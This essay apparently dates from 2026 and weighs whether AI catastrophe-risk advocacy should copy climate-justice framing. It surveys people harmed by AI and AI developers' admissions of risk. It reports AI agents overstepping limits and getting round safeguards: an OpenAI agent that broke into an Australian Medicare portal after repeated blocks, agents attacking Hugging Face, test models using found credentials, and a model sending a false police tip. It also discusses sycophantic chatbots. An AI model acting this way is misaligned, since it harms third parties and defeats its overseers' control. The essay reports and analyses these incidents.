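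| Workers who lost jobs | Yes | Seldom certain | Doubtful: the employer made the decision | Partial: people gradually lose influence as machines replace them | Low for retraining, moderate for limits on the pace of replacement |
| Data labellers | Yes | Yes: the work exists to train AI | Yes, though usually behind a contractor | Weak: the injury comes from working conditions | None, or slightly negative |
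| People wrongly arrested after face recognition | Yes | Partly: police also failed to check | Rarely a leading developer | Weak: officials trusted a wrong answer | Low for rules on police work |
| People affected when AI agents acted outside their instructions | Hardly any so far | Yes: the companies' own records show it | Yes | Strong: an agent got round refusals | High for controls on agents |

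### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists their claims as defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and unfair competition.

Other families also sued, and in early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August the court was choosing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco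 Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and none had produced a verdict.

The alleged harms go beyond suicide. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. OpenAI argued that the case was too similar to one in state court, but a judge let it go ahead (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

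These families have the strongest claim to public sympathy of any group here, and the company they blame is among the most advanced developers. But the harm is harder to trace. OpenAI answered the Raines that Adam had already been suicidal for years, had broken its terms of use, and had received more than 100 suggestions from ChatGPT to seek help. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The families' lawyers can read every word the product produced, an advantage that climate plaintiffs lack. Even so, Adam's parents still have to persuade a jury that he would have lived if ChatGPT had not said what it did.

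The way AI systems are trained links these harms to catastrophe risk. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, which can teach a model to flatter and agree when it should object. In late April 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model he had used, because the update was too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. Researchers who fear a loss of control expect a similar gap between what training rewards and what developers want, in systems that can do far more damage. The resemblance is only partial, because a chatbot that tells a lonely boy what he seems to want to hear is not escaping anyone's control, and its developer can withdraw it within days.

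### Age limits and adult victims

The usual remedy is to add protections for children. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August 2026. Character.AI, a popular service for chatting with invented characters, barred minors from open-ended chats after several families sued. These measures may save lives, but a company could adopt all of them and still build a system that deceives its developers.

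Age limits don't cover all the victims. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the dead in five of the early suits as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A rule for minors would have covered two of them. For a remedy that might have helped all five, the families would have to ask for something broader, such as independent tests, before a model's release, of how it responds to distressed people. A regulator able to demand those tests could also demand tests for dangerous capabilities.

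Eight American states have come closest to joining the two concerns. On 14 October 2026 their attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated suits, after Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as false claims of safety, especially to parents. But the states also complain of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively against the user's wishes. They cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing, and of breaking a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. A court order that corrected both failings would protect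 teenagers and reduce catastrophic risk.

The suits may well have limited results. They follow a consumer-protection approach that won $942 million from Meta, and a settlement with OpenAI could likewise consist of money and better settings for teenagers. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply, which focuses on parental controls, break reminders and protections for young people. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, which makes the litigation look partisan but also means that suing AI companies, unlike suing oil companies, is not mainly a Democratic project.

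### Deepfakes, wrongful arrests and data labelling

The victims in these three groups are easy to find, but the AI system is often connected to their injuries through the actions of someone other than a leading AI developer.

People depicted in sexual deepfakes can prove that AI was involved, because the image would not otherwise exist. In early 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI, the company that built Grok, over images of herself. Many other victims were targeted by an anonymous classmate using an obscure app. Naming victims can also send strangers looking for the pictures, so a campaign that names a victim may harm her again.

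Campaigners have mostly asked platforms to take the images down, and a 2025 American law gives platforms 48 hours to do so after a victim's request. Removal repairs some of the damage but does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Requiring developers to stop their models from producing such images has more in common with preventing misuse by terrorists, because both depend on safeguards that determined users can't easily remove. The overlap is still limited, since a company could block nude images reliably but do badly at blocking instructions for a weapon.

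Robert Williams, a Black man living in Detroit, is a well-known victim of face recognition. Police arrested him in 2020 after software wrongly matched him to a thief. The software came from a specialised vendor, and officers chose to rely on it. Detroit later agreed that its police would not arrest people based on a match alone, a sensible rule that would not constrain any company building advanced AI. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* urges activists to link wrongful arrests with insiders' warnings about existential risk. The connection is loose, because although both involve people trusting a machine too much, Williams was harmed by a weak system's mistake and the catastrophe people fear involves a powerful system.

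Data labellers prepare the examples and ratings that AI systems learn from. Time magazine reported in 2023 that a contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than two dollars an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Several of the workers later described lasting trauma. Data labellers are the closest counterpart to climate justice's frontline communities, and the remedy for them is better pay, psychological care and the right to refuse disturbing material.

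But OpenAI wanted those labels for a filter that would stop its models from producing such material. A campaign for stronger safeguards could therefore create more of this work under the same conditions unless it also demanded better ones. Advocates can support both demands, as climate campaigners can support both solar power and the people who mine its materials, but they can't claim that one demand follows from the other.

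### Neighbours of data centres

Opposition to data centres is by far the largest popular movement connected with AI. By 2026 more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against them, and the number of groups had more than doubled in the first three months of the year. Local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed a further $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A petition with about 1,800 signatures was enough to end a project in one small Pennsylvania town. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre near their community.

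The totals exaggerate the effect on AI, since a delayed project may go ahead later and a company that one county refuses can build in another. Even so, they contrast sharply with protests about catastrophe. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a rally against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

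People who live near data centres complain about water, electricity bills, noise and lost landscape. In Memphis, where xAI ran gas turbines before it had air permits for them, the nearest residents were mostly Black and already lived among heavy industry. They could have made almost the same argument as the Warren County protesters. In a British trial, environmental harms also made people more willing to act than any other AI harm did.

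These harms don't depend on what the computers are doing. The same building would be just as loud if it stored photographs, so the causal link to catastrophe is very weak. The remedy is more relevant to catastrophe risk. A firm limit on new data centres would slow AI developers down, because they need enormous amounts of computing power to train advanced AI.

Most neighbours of data centres can get what they want without a limit on computing power. A company can satisfy them by paying for its own power lines, using less water or moving twenty miles away, and still train the same model. It can also offer money, as in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, where flyers for a $165 billion project promised residents hundreds of millions in investment and well-paid jobs. Even a national moratorium might send construction to countries with weaker oversight. Neighbours could still become powerful allies of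 a campaign to limit computing power, provided they want fewer data centres everywhere, not only near home.

### People who lost work

Companies that cut jobs in the United States now cite AI more often than any other reason. Many of the workers who lost those jobs may be victims of AI, but an employer may cite AI because it sounds better than falling sales. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. A graduate who can't find a first job may be one of the people affected, but she will probably never know whether AI was the reason. The Swiss women had the same difficulty, because it was easier to show that heat killed people like them than to show that it endangered each of them.

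It is also unclear whom she should blame. The company that didn't hire her is a better target for a union than for a campaign about extinction. Hollywood's writers and actors struck in 2023, demanding safeguards against AI-written scripts and digital copies of performers. Their clear adversary was the studios, which were customers of AI companies.

Job loss to AI is linked to catastrophe through what researchers call gradual disempowerment. If machines do nearly all the work, governments and companies may have little reason to consider what people want, and humans could lose control without any sudden takeover. On that account, an illustrator who loses her job to AI has experienced a very early stage of the problem. Retraining and severance pay would help her but would not stop the process. A rule that slowed the replacement of workers would do more to counter it, but it would have to cover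 the whole economy, because people can lose influence even if every firm treats its staff decently.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, researchers at OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to access non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

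The portal let anyone request published statistics. OpenAI later explained that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through this public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" and found a way around repeated blocks.

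This is the closest causal match of any case here. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to break into anything. It had an ordinary goal, met a barrier that reflected what people wanted, and treated it as something to get around. Researchers fear a far more capable system that would treat shutdown commands or limits on its access the same way. The match is imperfect, because the agent was still trying to finish its assigned task, and nothing suggests that it sought lasting access or resisted correction.

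It is hard to identify people whom this incident harmed. When a journalist asked how many of Australia's 27 million people had been affected, Albanese replied that there was no evidence that any had been. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was affected, since it had to investigate and repair it. A government can make an effective plaintiff, as Boulder has shown, but few people will protest over harm to a statistics server.

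The government responded anyway. Albanese spoke to Altman, set up a taskforce, referred the incident to a parliamentary committee and said that it would inform planned legislation on AI standards. "Humans must remain in control," he said. The breach strengthened a policy he was already planning, as did public annoyance that OpenAI had taken until September to report it. Still, the case shows that a minister can respond to a narrowly avoided injury, which crowds seldom do.

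The agent was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Age limits, warning labels and most product rules would not have applied to it. Rules on what companies may let unreleased models do on the open internet would have applied, as would requirements to monitor agents and report incidents quickly. These are also among the first measures that people worried about losing control of AI would choose.

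### Sympathy and the remedy

Remedies for the harms that attract the most sympathy tend not to reduce catastrophic risk, and the harms whose causes most resemble those of a catastrophe have almost no victims who could speak publicly. This is partly because AI systems already used by millions of people can injure many of them, while companies have so far mostly fixed or contained the failures that would make those systems uncontrollable. No responsible campaigner can wish for it, but an uncontrolled agent that injured thousands of people would create victims who both attract sympathy and have a causal link to catastrophic risk.

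Campaigners could hope that a narrow complaint leads to broad regulation. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram had recommended to her. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 went well beyond children's feeds and gave a regulator wide powers over platforms. Ministers have since moved to bring AI chatbots within it. An AI law first written to protect teenagers could expand in the same way. But the British Act expanded to cover more kinds of harmful content, and a regulator experienced in content may know little about testing whether a model deceives its developers. Campaigners who want that kind of testing would need to get powers over it into the original law.

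The commentator Anton Leicht worries about the opposite outcome, and told Transformer that a movement trying to address everyone's concerns would end up dropping existential risk. Legislators who have passed a popular child-safety law may feel they have dealt with AI. A coalition also has limited time with legislators, and its largest members will decide how to use that time.

### Speaking for Mathias Habib

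Mathias Habib died by suicide at 15. His family's suit alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. In a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organisations that brought the case, his father, Charbel, says that "AI is beneficial to humanity". He expects it to help cure cancer and raise productivity, and asks only why a company needs to engage with children at all. In the same release, Radu Lelutiu, a lawyer in two related suits, calls the cases further evidence that "the AI arms race must be stopped".

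A campaigner who put Mathias's photograph on a banner demanding a halt to AI would be using a dead boy to support something his father does not appear to believe. That is wrong even if a halt is a good idea, because the family has a claim to decide what their loss stands for. It would also be unwise, because a father who objects publicly can quickly destroy a campaign's credibility. Climate activists have had similar warnings, for example from Scottish villagers who opposed gas drilling but did not want anyone to turn their case into one about the climate.

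Some advocates invite the suspicion that they are using present victims to advance another cause. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that his main concern was existential risk but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He was open about this, but a bereaved parent may still object.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that present harms and extinction risk have a common cause. He calls job losses, surveillance and harm to children "symptoms" of unaccountable investors and executives concentrating power in their companies. If he is right, asking victims to join a campaign against that cause does not mislead them. McCoy says organisers on the left already put the people most affected at the centre because those people "are going to fight the hardest".

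The reply works only if the common cause is specific. Nearly any injury by a large company could be called a symptom of unaccountable power, just as some climate activists could trace every wrong to capitalism. Under a stricter standard, a victim would fit the frame only if the demand would probably have helped them even if no catastrophe were ever coming. Independent testing before release might have caught the behaviour the chatbot families describe, so they and the people worried about extinction can honestly ask for it together. Controls on agents would have protected the Medicare portal. A limit on computing power would spare some neighbours of data centres, but it would not have protected Robert Williams.

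Campaigners would also have to tell victims the campaign's whole purpose at the start, let them help write the demands, and accept it if victims leave after winning their own demands. On those terms, a campaign could reasonably ask Charbel Habib to support independent tests of chatbots. If he agreed, it could use his son's name for that demand, but would need to ask him again before using the name to call for a pause.

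## AI developers who admit catastrophic risk

The slogan "Exxon knew" depends on a contrast between private knowledge and public denial. The heads of several leading AI companies have publicly warned for years that their technology could cause human extinction. Anyone who wants to hold these companies responsible needs an accusation that works even though they have admitted the danger.

### On the record

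Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not.

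The warnings became more specific in 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September, he discussed the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The same month, Altman described "two ways AI progress could go very badly" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). On 30 November he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

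Investors can read a milder version in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the public. About 90 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the central passage, which describes concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warns that even the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic incident.

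Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The passage does say that concerns "have been raised" inside and outside the company, and it does not make clear whether Anthropic shares them. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had been much plainer in September: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

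Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, so a long list of dangers is a legal precaution as well as an admission. The State of AI, a small news site, had predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would describe extinction in milder terms. The filing is therefore weak evidence of what executives believe, but the company would find it very hard to claim later that nobody had foreseen a catastrophe.

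### Oil and AI, part by part

| Part of the narrative | Exxon | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Accurate internal forecasts | Public estimates that nobody can yet check |
| Concealment or denial | Advertorials that cast doubt on the science | Little about the main danger, some about particular incidents |
| Continued sale | Yes | Yes, and the danger can begin before any sale |
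| Harm | Already under way | The catastrophe has not happened |

AI developers have no forecasts like Exxon's, only judgments of probability. Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10% within a decade. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave 5% for extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. If a catastrophe happened, saying "they knew" would therefore claim too much, and "they thought it might kill us" would be closer to the evidence.

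Oil does most of its damage to the climate when customers burn it, but an AI system can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's internal agent did at the Medicare portal. Accusations against AI companies should therefore cover what they build and run internally as well as what they sell.

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* counts the AI industry's openness about risk as an advantage. For much of the climate movement's history, few people in the fossil-fuel industry acknowledged the problem, whereas many AI practitioners acknowledge AI's risks and some support efforts to address them. That should make it easier to write a law, but it also means campaigners lack the story of betrayal that made the Exxon documents so useful.

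AI developers can also promise more than oil companies could. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, observes that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because oil companies could point to heat, transport and jobs. Still, companies blamed for a risk are harder to cast as villains when they may also cure the audience's diseases.

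### Knowing the danger and carrying on

If developers did not hide the danger, campaigners can accuse them of recklessness rather than concealment. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes two weeks in June 2026 when both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models yet, and filed confidentially to go public.

The accusation also comes from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them and raced anyway. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools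 to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, but on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. A couple of weeks later, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

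American tort law, which covers claims for injury, has a definition of recklessness that suits this charge. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary for judges, a person is reckless if:

- she knows of the risk of harm, or knows facts that make it obvious to anyone in her position; and
- the precaution that would reduce the risk is so small a burden, compared with the size of the risk, that failing to take it shows indifference.

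The developers' own statements are strong evidence that they knew of the risk. The dispute would be about what precautions they should have taken. Suppose that delaying a model by six weeks cut the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives on average, and almost any commercial cost would seem small by comparison. But if a rival released an equally dangerous model during those six weeks, the delay might save nobody. A plaintiff would therefore have to prove what competitors would have done, which is far harder than proving what Altman or Amodei believed.

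A company that spends heavily on safety is also hard to accuse of indifference. The accusation is easier to make against a company that promised such spending and then fell short, as the American states now suing OpenAI say it did.

### Incidents disclosed late

A company that speaks openly about extinction risk can still be slow to disclose incidents involving its own systems. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about June's Medicare breach until September. On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

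Detecting an incident and reporting it are different duties. A company that takes two months to notice what its model did has a monitoring problem, which is evidence of carelessness, while a company that notices within a day but waits two months to tell the victim is concealing something. Outsiders mostly depend on the company to tell them when it noticed.

Some incidents became public in fair detail. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, describes Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Amodei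 did not play down the Hugging Face attack either, although it was easier for him to discuss because it was a competitor's failure. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, others tried to explain the attack away as a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off.

Whistleblowers have made more serious claims. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If internal documents showed that executives gave each other much higher estimates than they gave the public, the case would start to resemble Exxon's. At present the evidence is mostly employees' accounts, and because a public estimate already goes up to 25%, a higher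 private one would be less damaging than what Exxon's advertorials hid.

In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the report. Also in 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had stolen details from an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023, and that executives had told staff but not the public.

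A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But it focuses on incidents that injure people or reveal a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so a company could probably choose not to report an intrusion that hurt nobody.

This charge is the closest of the three to the one against Exxon. The charge is that someone at the company knows about a particular failure, keeps it from the people affected, and continues to run similar systems. Lawyers could prove this with dated messages, without predicting the future. But the injuries so far are small, which limits how much anger the charge can cause.

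### Asking for rules and lobbying against them

Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI. A month later, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. In 2024 the company opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Its president, Greg Brockman, later helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws.

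Anthropic's record is different. It endorsed the California reporting law in 2025, and in early 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Accusing "the AI companies" on this point would be unfair to Anthropic, and the industry is small enough for campaigners to name the company they mean.

A company can oppose one bill without being a hypocrite, since it might sincerely want a federal licence and think fifty state laws would be a mess. To show duplicity, campaigners need evidence that a company asked in private for the opposite of what it requested in public. American lobbying reports list the money spent and the bills discussed, but usually not the lobbyist's position, so the best evidence comes from leaks and from governments that release correspondence.

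Companies may also tell investors something different from what they say elsewhere. In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's prospectus a month later made recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warned that the company would lose to rivals without it. Both documents were public, so Anthropic was not hiding the conflict between its aims. In November Amodei proposed a legal limit on how fast recursive self-improvement could proceed, which would resolve the conflict only if it also applied to his competitors.

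### The case for a careful company in the lead

Amodei gives the developers' defence at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many organisations can build powerful AI, including some in authoritarian states, so one company's withdrawal would not stop it.
2. The danger is not fixed. It depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and on how societies govern them.
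3. A careful company near the front can invent safety methods that others copy, and can push competitors to match its practices.
4. It can also share detailed accounts of the risks and argue for rules that cover everyone.
5. The world is therefore safer with the company than without it, even though it builds something dangerous.

To put pressure on competitors, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

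In this account, AI developers' warnings are useful because governments are unlikely to regulate a danger that the industry denies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politicians to Tolkien's Treebeard, an ancient tree-creature who takes a whole day to say hello. A company that stayed silent to avoid blame would make politicians act even more slowly.

Anthropic has also made some sacrifices for safety. It has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that this is "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing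 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, so the delay counts in the company's favour.

The delay may not count for much, since the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), responding for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. No American lead over China is that long, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and then an international deal. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique of Anthropic, asks its staff to say in advance what evidence would make them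 leave. Anthropic could usefully say in advance what evidence would make it stop.

The defence depends mainly on comparing the chance of catastrophe with and without the careful company, which nobody can do. Suppose the chance is 15% without the company and 12% with it. The company has then done enormous good, even though it is building something with a 12% chance of ending in disaster. But Amodei concedes that being in the lead also accelerates the field. If that acceleration raised the 12% to 16%, the company would have done enormous harm, with the same good intentions and safety research.

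Exxon could have offered a version of this defence, since Aramco would have sold oil to Exxon's customers if Exxon had not. Few climate campaigners would have accepted it. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar case, in which George, a chemist who hates chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them that a more zealous colleague will take if he refuses. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept. Amodei has a stronger case than Exxon, because an AI developer can do more than an oil company to make its product safer, but a weaker case than George, who would slow the research by taking the job.

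In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He adds that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the company's employees earn will eventually apply for a job there. This is a good objection to relying on voluntary oversight, but less of an objection to Amodei's warnings. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators.

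### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Some critics think the developers exaggerate. They argue that a company that says its product might destroy the world is also advertising the product's power, which raises the company's valuation and invites rules that only large incumbents can afford. The stock market listings strengthened this suspicion. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes a description of the debate as ranging from the end of humanity to "marketing hype".

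The timing of the early warnings is evidence against the claim that they are marketing. Altman published his before OpenAI existed, and Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded. Coxon said when he resigned that this was "not a marketing stunt", and he no longer had a product to sell. Researchers outside the companies also report substantial probabilities of catastrophe. A company that wanted to use extinction as an advertisement would probably have mentioned it more prominently than in a passive sentence in its prospectus.

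Self-interest could still affect which risks a company warns about. Stories about superintelligence make an AI developer look better than stories about a lonely teenager or a breached server do. Karpf's view is roughly that Amodei's belief is both sincere and convenient.

Campaigners have to choose between citing the developers' warnings as an admission and dismissing them as advertising. If the warnings are advertising, they are not evidence that the developers are knowingly endangering everybody. A coalition will confuse its audience if one speaker says "they admit it could kill us" and the next says "they made that up to sell shares."

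### What candour does to blame

In court, admitting a danger weakens claims of deceit and failure to warn. Tobacco companies benefited from this. After Congress required health warnings on cigarettes, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that smokers could not sue on the ground that later advertisements should have warned them more clearly, though they could still sue for fraud. But a warning protects a seller best against people who read it and chose to take the risk. An AI catastrophe would also kill people who had never used a chatbot or read a prospectus, and a developer that warns its investors has not obtained anyone else's consent to the risk.

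A company that discloses a risk can still mislead investors by presenting it as hypothetical when it has already occurred. The federal appeals court that covers California held this in rulings against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023. An AI developer that warned of rogue agents in general terms without disclosing one it had already caught could face the same claim.

Admissions also help plaintiffs prove recklessness, which can justify punitive damages. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller incidents, set high enough to reflect the risk that the same conduct would cause an uninsurable catastrophe. Anthropic's warning about insurers would help a plaintiff make that argument, which remains largely untested.

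If the company that is most candid about the risk attracts the most lawsuits and protests, the others will say less, and the public will know less about the danger. Campaigners can reduce this problem by blaming companies for what they do, such as starting a larger training run before finishing an investigation, and using their admissions only as proof that they understood the risk.

The evidence on public opinion is indirect. In an experiment the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003, people in a Manhattan park read about a company chairman who learns that a profitable plan will harm the environment, says he doesn't care, and goes ahead. 82% said he harmed it intentionally. When the side effect was a benefit, only 23% said he caused it intentionally. This suggests that people readily condemn someone who knows about a harm and proceeds. However, the chairman knew the harm would happen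 and did not care, whereas Amodei describes a possible harm and says he cares a great deal.

Mock jurors, however, tend to be more lenient when a defendant's own lawyer reveals damaging evidence before the opponent can, an effect psychologists call stealing thunder. AI developers' years of warnings about catastrophic risk may likewise have made people more lenient toward them.

No published message test seems to have compared an AI company that admits a catastrophic risk with one that hides it. Researchers could run such a test cheaply by describing the same company, product and danger to three groups. They would tell one group that executives had warned the public, another that executives had concealed the risk, and the third nothing about what executives had said. They could then ask how much each group blamed the company and whether its members would sign a petition for regulation. Without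 such a test, campaigners can only guess whether an admission will make people as angry as a cover-up.

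## Whether the climate lesson transfers to AI catastrophe risk

A campaigner who fears an AI catastrophe might study the climate movement and decide to talk less about extinction and more about bereaved parents and noisy data centres. The reasoning behind that decision has five premises:

1. The climate justice frame helped climate advocacy.
2. It helped because it supplied living victims and named culprits.
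3. Advocacy about AI catastrophe lacks victims and culprits.
4. Stories of people whom AI has already harmed can supply them and move the public to act.
5. The resulting pressure would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should put the chance that all five are true at about one in three.

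### What AI campaigners would be copying

The first premise is partly true. The justice frame helped bring unions and environmental justice groups into the 2014 march in New York. But the climate strikes drew their largest crowds when Thunberg was talking about a stolen future, and in tests, messages about the next generation usually did at least as well as messages about polluters. Most of the policies that justice campaigners won did more to change who benefits than to change carbon emissions.

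The second premise is uncertain, because mounting damage from warming may have helped the climate justice frame succeed as much as naming victims and culprits did. An AI campaign could copy the frame's wording without having comparable damage to point to.

The third premise is only half true. Culprits are easy to identify, since a few companies build the most advanced systems and their leaders have publicly described the danger, but campaigners can't point to anyone who has suffered the catastrophe.

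An imagined victim may partly substitute for a real one. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased face recognition or a harmful chatbot. Stories about one person raised concern more than versions that gave statistics. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI, was the only one that did not come from a news report. The identifiable victim effect has replicated poorly for donations, and this experiment measured concern, not action. Still, the result is some evidence that a future danger can be made vivid without a real victim.

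### Extinction in last place

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tested the fourth premise more directly. In a preregistered trial from March 2026, it randomly assigned arguments about AI's harms to 3,467 British adults, then measured how willing they were to act. The 11 arguments covered harms from job losses and surveillance to human extinction.

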